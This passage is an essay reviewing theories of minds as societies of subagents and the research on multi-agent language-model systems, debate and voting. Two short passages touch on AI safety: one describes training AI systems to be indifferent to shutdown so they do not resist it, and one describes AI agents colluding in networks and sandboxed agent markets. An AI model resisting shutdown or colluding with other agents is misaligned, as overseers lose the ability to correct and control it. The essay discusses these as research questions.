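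If the first trade has probability *p*, accepting both gives Alice 4*p* − 1 and Bob 3 − 4*p*, so both gain only when *p* is between 1/4 and 3/4. At 90 per cent, Bob would lose 0.6 on average and refuse to sign. They could still agree to accept the second trade every time and the first only one time in five, which gives Alice +0.44 and Bob +0.12. That policy suits an agent that maximises a different sum, in which Bob's utility counts three times as much as Alice's. So the merged agent's goals depend on the bargain that created it. Soares accepts that the members' utilities alone don't determine the bargain, and says they also need a shared idea of what is fair.

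The agreement also has to be binding, because once the first trade arrives, Bob is certain to lose by honouring it and would be better off with his veto back. Soares argues that intelligent agents who want resources will find ways to make such deals hold. The character who speaks for Wentworth accepts this for very capable agents, but says the pancreas and the thalamus aren't going to start making side trades. He still expects most humans to be better described as systems that can't be exploited than as single utility maximisers.

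That seems right for people. In the passage Sotala quotes, Minsky says that when we promise ourselves a reward for working, "we don't always keep our bargains". If the parts of a mind can't hold each other to a deal, the mind can't easily get the gains shown in the table.

### Thornley's objection

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the coherence arguments at an earlier step. The arguments need a theorem showing that agents that don't maximise expected utility are liable to choose strategies worse, by their own standards, than others they could have chosen. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems people usually cite and found that none shows this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness.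 It contains nothing about waste or exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an alternative, but it assumes complete preferences.

Completeness therefore needs its own argument, and the usual one is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with. In Thornley's example of an incomplete preference, someone prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor a long-lost wedding album to the other, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change that. So they might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer.

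Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The owner has given up the egg with the dollar, so they refuse the egg without it and keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it will do later. So an advanced AI could have incomplete preferences without being exploitable.

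Some readers replied that "coherence theorem" was always a loose term for any result that links avoiding some kind of waste to some kind of consistency. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't provide the missing theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument is harder to answer, because it concerns missed gains and Thornley's policy only prevents losses. Still, an agent can take the gains without having complete preferences. It could prefer the plan of accepting both trades in the table to refusing both, while having no preference between either trade alone and no trade. It would behave like a single maximiser when those trades came up and could leave other pairs of options unranked. The members' agreement removes the rule that a missing preference means staying put, which was Wentworth's interpretation and not part of the definition.

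The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, so that they have no reason to resist or seek it. If capable agents tend to fill in their missing preferences, this safeguard could weaken over time.

### Kulveit's agents made of agents

In a 2018 post, Jan Kulveit combined multi-agent models of the mind with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. He asked what it would mean to align an AI with a person whose parts want different things. Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, and the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* covers his work on the subject (Filan, 2024).

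In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) made the general case, in a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude, that it is often useful to treat both a whole and its parts as agents, such as a corporation and its departments or a state and its citizens. Kulveit's test, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that it makes sense to call something an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps you predict it. A corporation would usually pass, while a crowd in a shopping centre probably wouldn't.

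Kulveit thinks a good mathematical theory of such systems is missing, and compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory. The theory should describe the whole and its parts with the same kind of mathematical object, and it should cover conflicts between levels, such as a group gaining agency at its members' expense. A model in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails the first requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Wentworth's committee has a similar problem, since its members have complete preferences and the committee doesn't. After the merger, the pair has complete preferences like its members, but no conflict is left to describe.

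Kulveit hopes such a theory would help with AI systems that learn several goals in training, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, and then have to reconcile them. He would also like it to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. For example, some people suppress their conflicting desires, while he tries to reach arrangements that all of his desires can trust.

A reviewer on LessWrong proposed a small model of when two agents form a third. Each agent picks heads, tails or a coin flip. If both flip, each can be pursuing a goal, because flipping is the best choice against an opponent who would exploit anything predictable. But the double flip can't be explained as the pair's single best choice, because whatever the pair wanted from the two coins, choosing the outcome directly would do at least as well as leaving it to chance. Two agents with goals may therefore form a pair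 that has no goal of its own.

One commenter asked whether Kulveit expected the first AI with general human-level intelligence to be a system of subagents. Kulveit replied that it would be reasonable to model it as composite in much the same way as a human mind. He added that a higher-level agent needn't be more powerful than its parts, since a university's tea appreciation society is also an agent made of agents, though a weak one. The commenter still thought that even the human mind was poorly modelled as several agents, an idea he considered more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He thought an AI's components would have different abilities and tendencies without being much like agents.

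On present evidence, the commenter has the better case about components. Researchers have found features and circuits inside language models that do specialised jobs, and they haven't needed to attribute goals to them to predict what they do. Kulveit's argument is stronger for groups of people or of whole AI systems, whose members are plainly agents.

### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a similar programme in 2025 for what he called a scale-free theory of intelligent agency, which should apply to a person's subagents, to the person and to a country. He treats every agent as a coalition of subagents that compete and cooperate, and he acknowledges that this was the core premise of *The Society of Mind*. Minsky wasn't a recognised predecessor of Sotala's model, as he is of Ngo's theory, but Ngo's subagents do much more than Minsky's.

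Ngo doubts that subagents would agree to merge into one maximiser of a weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible, and each extra cake is worth as much to them as the last. The merged agent can't value a fair split for its own sake. It gives all the cake to whoever's utility has more weight, and if the weights are equal, it doesn't care who gets what.

A reader objected that Alice should be happy with a deal that gives her slightly more than twice as many cakes half the time and none otherwise. The table of trades uses the same reasoning, and Ngo agreed that it works for ideal bargainers. But real bargainers would have reasons to mislead each other about their circumstances, and whoever got no cake would have a reason to break the deal.

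Ngo therefore proposes that subagents agree on a procedure that gives none of them an incentive to cheat, as when one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. For a whole mind, he suggests that subagents settle their predictions through a betting market, bid in auctions for the right to carry out plans, and vote on values. He describes the work as vague and tentative.

They also require capable parts. In an earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, Ngo assumes that subagents have situational awareness, or some understanding of their own circumstances, and admits that this is speculative. In a later discussion, he said that dividing agents into smaller ones eventually produces parts limited to very simple domains. These parts might resemble Minsky's agents, but they could hardly bargain or trade in a market.

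Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) give part of this programme a mathematical form in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each subagent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes, and treat an outcome as better for a subagent the more probability the subagent assigns to it. To combine subagents, they raise each one's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiply the results for each outcome, and rescale them to add up to one. This matches how the last layer of a language model adds up contributions to the score of each possible next word.

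Suppose two equally weighted subagents both give a walk 80 per cent. The first gives reading 19 per cent and cooking 1 per cent, and the second swaps those two figures. Combining them raises the walk to about 90 per cent and leaves about 5 per cent for each of the others. Both subagents gain because they share a favourite and each lowers the probability of the other's second choice. By the paper's measure, the average logarithm of a subagent's own probabilities, each subagent's score rises from about −0.54 to −0.51.

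Lee and colleagues prove that subagents can combine so that all of them gain when there are three or more outcomes, but not when there are only two or when the subagents simply average their probabilities. These theorems describe which coalitions could exist. They don't identify any subagents in a trained model, and many different sets of probabilities combine to give the same output.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ask when a group counts as one agent. Like Kulveit, they use prediction as the test, but they also require the prediction to hold when something in the system changes. One of their examples is a common two-part design for learning programs. An actor chooses whatever action a critic scores highest, while the critic adjusts its scores only to match the real rewards. The pair can behave as one agent that aims at reward, even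 though neither part does. They also require an agent's behaviour to change with its circumstances, because otherwise anything could count as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

The paper cites Minsky for the view that minds consist of "agentic subsystems". This interpretation appears in much of the later literature, although the parts are mindless by Minsky's own definitions.

### Builder and Wrecker on a committee

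Minsky's Builder and Wrecker show how many assumptions these arguments require. Treating them as one of Wentworth's committees would first require assigning each a utility for every possible tower. Once the tower was tall enough for Wrecker to want to knock it down, Builder would veto its destruction and Wrecker might veto adding another block, leaving the tower untouched. If they could make binding agreements, they might agree in advance to knock the tower down at a certain height.

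Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the deadlock lets eating take over from play without a vote and without any agent comparing towers with food.

Results about how utility maximisers combine don't apply to parts like these, so they neither support nor refute Minsky's theory. They would be relevant if someone showed that his larger agencies, such as Work and Sleep, have stable preferences over outcomes, but his definitions don't require such preferences.

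## Societies of language models, 2023 to 2026

In May 2023, two research groups borrowed Minsky's phrase "society of mind" for systems built from language models. In this section, an agent is a complete language model, often with tools, and a multi-agent system is several agents exchanging messages to do one task. Each agent can hold a conversation or solve a maths problem alone, so it already has the intelligence that Minsky wanted his agents to lack.

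### The two papers that borrowed the phrase

Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, built societies of up to 129 members that communicate mainly in ordinary language. They credit both Minsky and their co-author Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed in 2015 that one neural network could learn to query another. One of their societies answers questions about photographs. A language model called the organizer breaks the question into simpler ones and sends them to three models that can interpret images. After several rounds, the organizer summarises the exchange and a second language model picks the answer. This society answered 67.4 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60.3 per cent for the best single model in the comparison. That model wasn't a member of the society, so the gap doesn't measure how much combining the models helped.

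The researchers called this arrangement a monarchy and compared it with a democracy, in which the members vote. Democracy did worse on the photographs, perhaps because the image models handled language poorly. It did better on a task about long videos, where four copies of ChatGPT each read a different part of a written narration. The 129-member society wrote prompts for an image generator. In it, 26 "artists" made proposals and 50 "critics" voted on them. The researchers judged its work only by looking at examples.

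*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler method, inspired by Minsky, in which copies of one model debate. In the first round, each copy answers the question alone. In the second, a program adds the other copies' answers to each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The program can repeat this for several rounds, and the answers usually converge.

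In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. One copy gives this answer immediately, while the other gives muddled reasoning and answers 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy corrects the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds, and answers 560. One round later, it also answers 595.

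Du and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate over two rounds. On arithmetic, a single copy got 67 per cent right, a majority vote among the copies 69 per cent, and debate 82 per cent. On school maths problems the figures were 77, 81 and 85 per cent, but the test used only a hundred problems, too few to distinguish debate from the vote. Debate also required generating at least twice as many answers as the vote.

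Still, debate sometimes produced a correct answer that neither model had given at first, which a vote can't do. In another problem, someone is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. At 40 per cent, a forced restart takes 20 minutes, and the download begins again from zero. ChatGPT first answered that the download would take 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After seeing Bard's answer, ChatGPT gave the correct one, 160. But Du and colleagues also saw debates converge on wrong answers, which the models confidently affirmed.

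### What debate adds to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. They tested five copies of a small open model on seven sets of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, one copy averaged 72.1 per cent, the best of nine forms of debate averaged 73.8 per cent, and a plain majority vote averaged 76.9 per cent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 per cent. Longer debates mostly did worse than short ones.

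They explain this with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The agent picks each answer with a probability proportional to its count. It then looks at everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's count each time that answer appears.

Suppose five agents all start with 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60 per cent of the time. On average, three of the five answers they see will be right and two wrong. The expected belief after the round is therefore

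(6 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.6

which is what it was before. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds in every round. Some debates drift towards the truth and others away from it, and the average stays put. A vote does help, because at least three of five independent agents will be right about 68 per cent of the time.

The theorem assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasoning behind them. In ordinary debates, the average accuracy of the individual agents stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. If agents could recognise a good argument, their beliefs would move towards the truth. To test how much this could help, Choi and colleagues made agents keep any correct answer they reached, which requires knowing the answers in advance. Qwen's average then rose to between 82 and 84 per cent.

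So for these small models, voting is the better use of compute. This is less clear for stronger models, which may be better at telling a sound argument from a bad one. The arithmetic results also conflict. Debate beat voting by 13 points in the 2023 experiment, but in Choi and colleagues' tests Qwen scored 99 per cent with a vote and 76 per cent after a two-round debate in which every agent saw every answer.

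Discussion can also do harm. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed discussions and found that many of the failures emerged only after the agents had seen each other's answers. Groups agreed too early or suppressed a correct minority. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often discussion hurts rather than helps.

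### Which tasks gain from a team

Developers also use multi-agent systems for longer jobs, such as writing software. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 records from seven such systems, whose failure rates ranged from 41 to 87 per cent. They attributed 44 per cent of the failures to the system's design, 32 per cent to poor coordination between agents, and 24 per cent to poor checking of the results. These figures do not show whether a single agent would have failed less often.

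In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the work and checks the results. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but lets the workers talk to each other. Every system had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each member of a team could use less computing than an agent working alone.

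The table gives the success rate of one agent and the relative change with three of the teams.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing real software | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

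On a sixth set of tasks, which involved working at a computer's command line, independent teams gained 2 per cent and centralised teams lost 19 per cent. Across all six sets, the average effect of using a team was −0.3 per cent.

The financial tasks are easy to divide because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft requires looking up a recipe, placing the materials and making the object, in that order. In one example, the team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, but neither was useful, and the team then used much of its budget on messages.

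Kim, Gu and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. In their statistical analysis, the term for this effect doesn't pass the stricter tests. The term that does pass shows only that teams tend to do well on tasks where a single agent does well. The office tasks are also an exception, since debate still helped a little even though one agent already succeeded on 63 per cent of them.

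The strongest models in the experiment, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. Equal budgets are the right way to test whether organisation itself helps, but people also use teams to finish a job sooner or to apply more computing to it than one agent could use. It then matters how much computing each added agent uses. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in app development, agents used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. These figures don't show whether the larger teams built better apps.

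### Voices inside one model

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), Kim, Lai and colleagues argue that this working often amounts to a conversation between several perspectives, even though only one model is running. They mention Minsky as a forerunner but don't use his mechanisms.

The researchers collected written reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from several ordinary models. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreements and reconciliations. After adjusting for length, they found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely to contain questions with answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base, and 21 points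 more likely to contain changes of viewpoint.

The judge then divided each text among perspectives and gave each perspective a personality and an area of expertise. In one case DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". The judge found seven perspectives, including one that suggested wordings and one that objected when a suggestion added something new. To test the judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated closely with the actual number, and it assigned 82 per cent of the text to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69 per cent when there were four.

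This is good evidence that the judge can tell real speakers apart. But it was not tested on one person thinking aloud, who also asks questions, objects and changes course. If the judge counted several speakers there too, its count for DeepSeek-R1 would be weak evidence of more than one speaker.

The steering experiment used a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers found a feature that becomes active on words like "Oh!" in conversation. They added it to the model's activity at every token while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Subtracting the feature instead lowered it to 23.8 per cent.

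So the conversational style does improve performance. But the steered model also checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, which helps when the task is to try many combinations, and a single solver could do that checking as well as two. The researchers attribute only about a fifth of the gain to checking and similar habits. The rest could come from a real exchange of perspectives or from another habit they didn't measure.

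They also trained small models on the same puzzles, rewarding correct answers and proper formatting. Conversational behaviour increased even though they did not reward it. Models that had first studied written dialogues learned faster than those that had studied monologues, reaching 38 per cent accuracy after 40 steps, compared with 28 per cent. The dialogues may have helped only because they contained more trial and error. A model that had studied neither eventually caught up.

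Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether such reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imitating a discussion. Their evidence supports the claim that writing this way helps the model reason. It doesn't establish that the voices are distinct agents, because they share one set of weights and one text, and the judge sets the boundaries between them.

### Intelligence as a property of groups

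Evans and Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote that study, took the idea much further in an essay with Benjamin Bratton, *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They argue that intelligence has always been social. Among primates, it grew with the size of the group. Language then let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without grasping their place in the economy. Language models, trained on the record of human communication, continue the series. The three therefore expect the next leap to resemble the growth of a city, with billions of people and AI agents working in shifting combinations, rather than a single machine improving itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.

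They also argue that training a model on human feedback resembles a parent correcting a child and can't scale to billions of agents. For safety, they would rely more on institutions, with roles like judge and jury that work the same way whoever fills them, and with AI systems that audit one another.

The equal-budget experiment is the most direct evidence against the first part of this, although Kim, Gu and colleagues didn't write it as a reply. If intelligence came mainly from social organisation, teams should usually beat a single agent with the same resources, and on average they gained nothing. Evans and colleagues could answer that the four designs were crude, since they complain that AI research has barely used what social scientists know about groups. That is fair, but their claim then becomes a prediction about better-organised teams. The essay also states that conversational structure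 "causally accounts for" the accuracy of reasoning models, a stronger claim than the steering experiment supports. One weakness of the comparison with human history is that people gain from joining a group partly because they know different things, whereas copies of one model begin with the same knowledge.

The case for institutions is sturdier, because large numbers of interacting agents will need rules even if they are no cleverer together than apart.

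Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that it could first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that have complementary skills but each fall short of AGI. In their example of a financial report, one agent finds the filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis and a fourth coordinates. Most safety methods assume instead that AGI will arrive as one model, which its developer can test before release.

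Their reasons are largely economic. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so there will be demand for cheaper specialists and for ways of connecting them. It might be unclear when a patchwork had arrived, and nobody would be responsible for testing the whole. A better orchestrator could also suddenly improve the network without any change to its members. They propose keeping markets of AI agents in controlled environments, cut off from the open internet and real financial systems, and watching for groups that can do things none of their members can do alone.

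Kim, Gu and colleagues' teams gained most on financial analysis. But those teams were copies of one general model, which could do a third of the tasks alone, so the gain came from dividing the work and not from complementary skills. When the researchers mixed stronger and weaker models on web searches, centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. That result counts against the patchwork idea, though not decisively, because the weaker models were cheaper generalists and not specialists.

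Single agents have also improved quickly. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models at the time could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a person a day or more, which makes it more likely that a single agent will reach general intelligence before a network does. The paper's safety argument still holds in a weaker form, because agents can collude or fail to coordinate long before a network amounts to general intelligence.

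### How much of this is Minsky's theory

Both 2023 papers cite Minsky as an inspiration, but his influence on them is mostly limited to the name and the general idea of many parts working together. His agents were narrow and varied, and most could not have understood each other, whereas the copies in a debate are identical, general-purpose and fluent in the same language. These systems are modeled on human societies, although Singh had warned against picturing Minsky's societies that way.

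Because of this difference, a society of language models explains less about intelligence than Minsky's does. Without its fellow agents, Builder can't build a tower, and nothing intelligent remains. But one of three copies of GPT-3.5 still solves 77 per cent of the school maths problems when it works alone. That ability comes from inside the model, so the exchange of messages doesn't explain it.

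Zhuge and colleagues treat the shared language as a great advantage, a "universal code" that makes it possible to add or replace members freely. But the language is also a bottleneck. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out that a single agent has access to the whole history of a task, while a team has to compress it into messages and loses some of it. Minsky and Papert had rejected message-passing as a model of the mind for a similar reason.

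Variety among agents seems to help a little, as Minsky would have expected. In the 2023 debates, telling the copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician raised their score on exam questions from 71.1 to 74.2 per cent. Choi and colleagues found a similar benefit on medical questions, where a debate between assigned roles slightly outperformed a vote. These agents are still copies of one model with different instructions. The society that answers questions about photographs is closer to Minsky's idea, because its image models have a skill that the organizer lacks. It did better when the image models supplied answers but did not help make the final decision.

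Societies of language models handle conflict in almost the opposite way to Minsky's. Debate pushes agents towards agreement, and a correct minority can give in to the majority. Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, a lasting disagreement lets some other agency take over. An orchestrator that checks its workers' results is a little closer to this principle, but it has to understand the work, whereas Minsky's supervisors were meant to manage without that understanding.

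Societies of language models resemble Minsky's 1986 book less than they resemble the draft he and Papert gave up on in the 1970s, which had "sub-persons" who advise, warn and forbid. Copies of ChatGPT correcting each other's arithmetic would fit easily into that draft, but by the standard of the 1986 book, each copy is itself a mind that still needs explaining.
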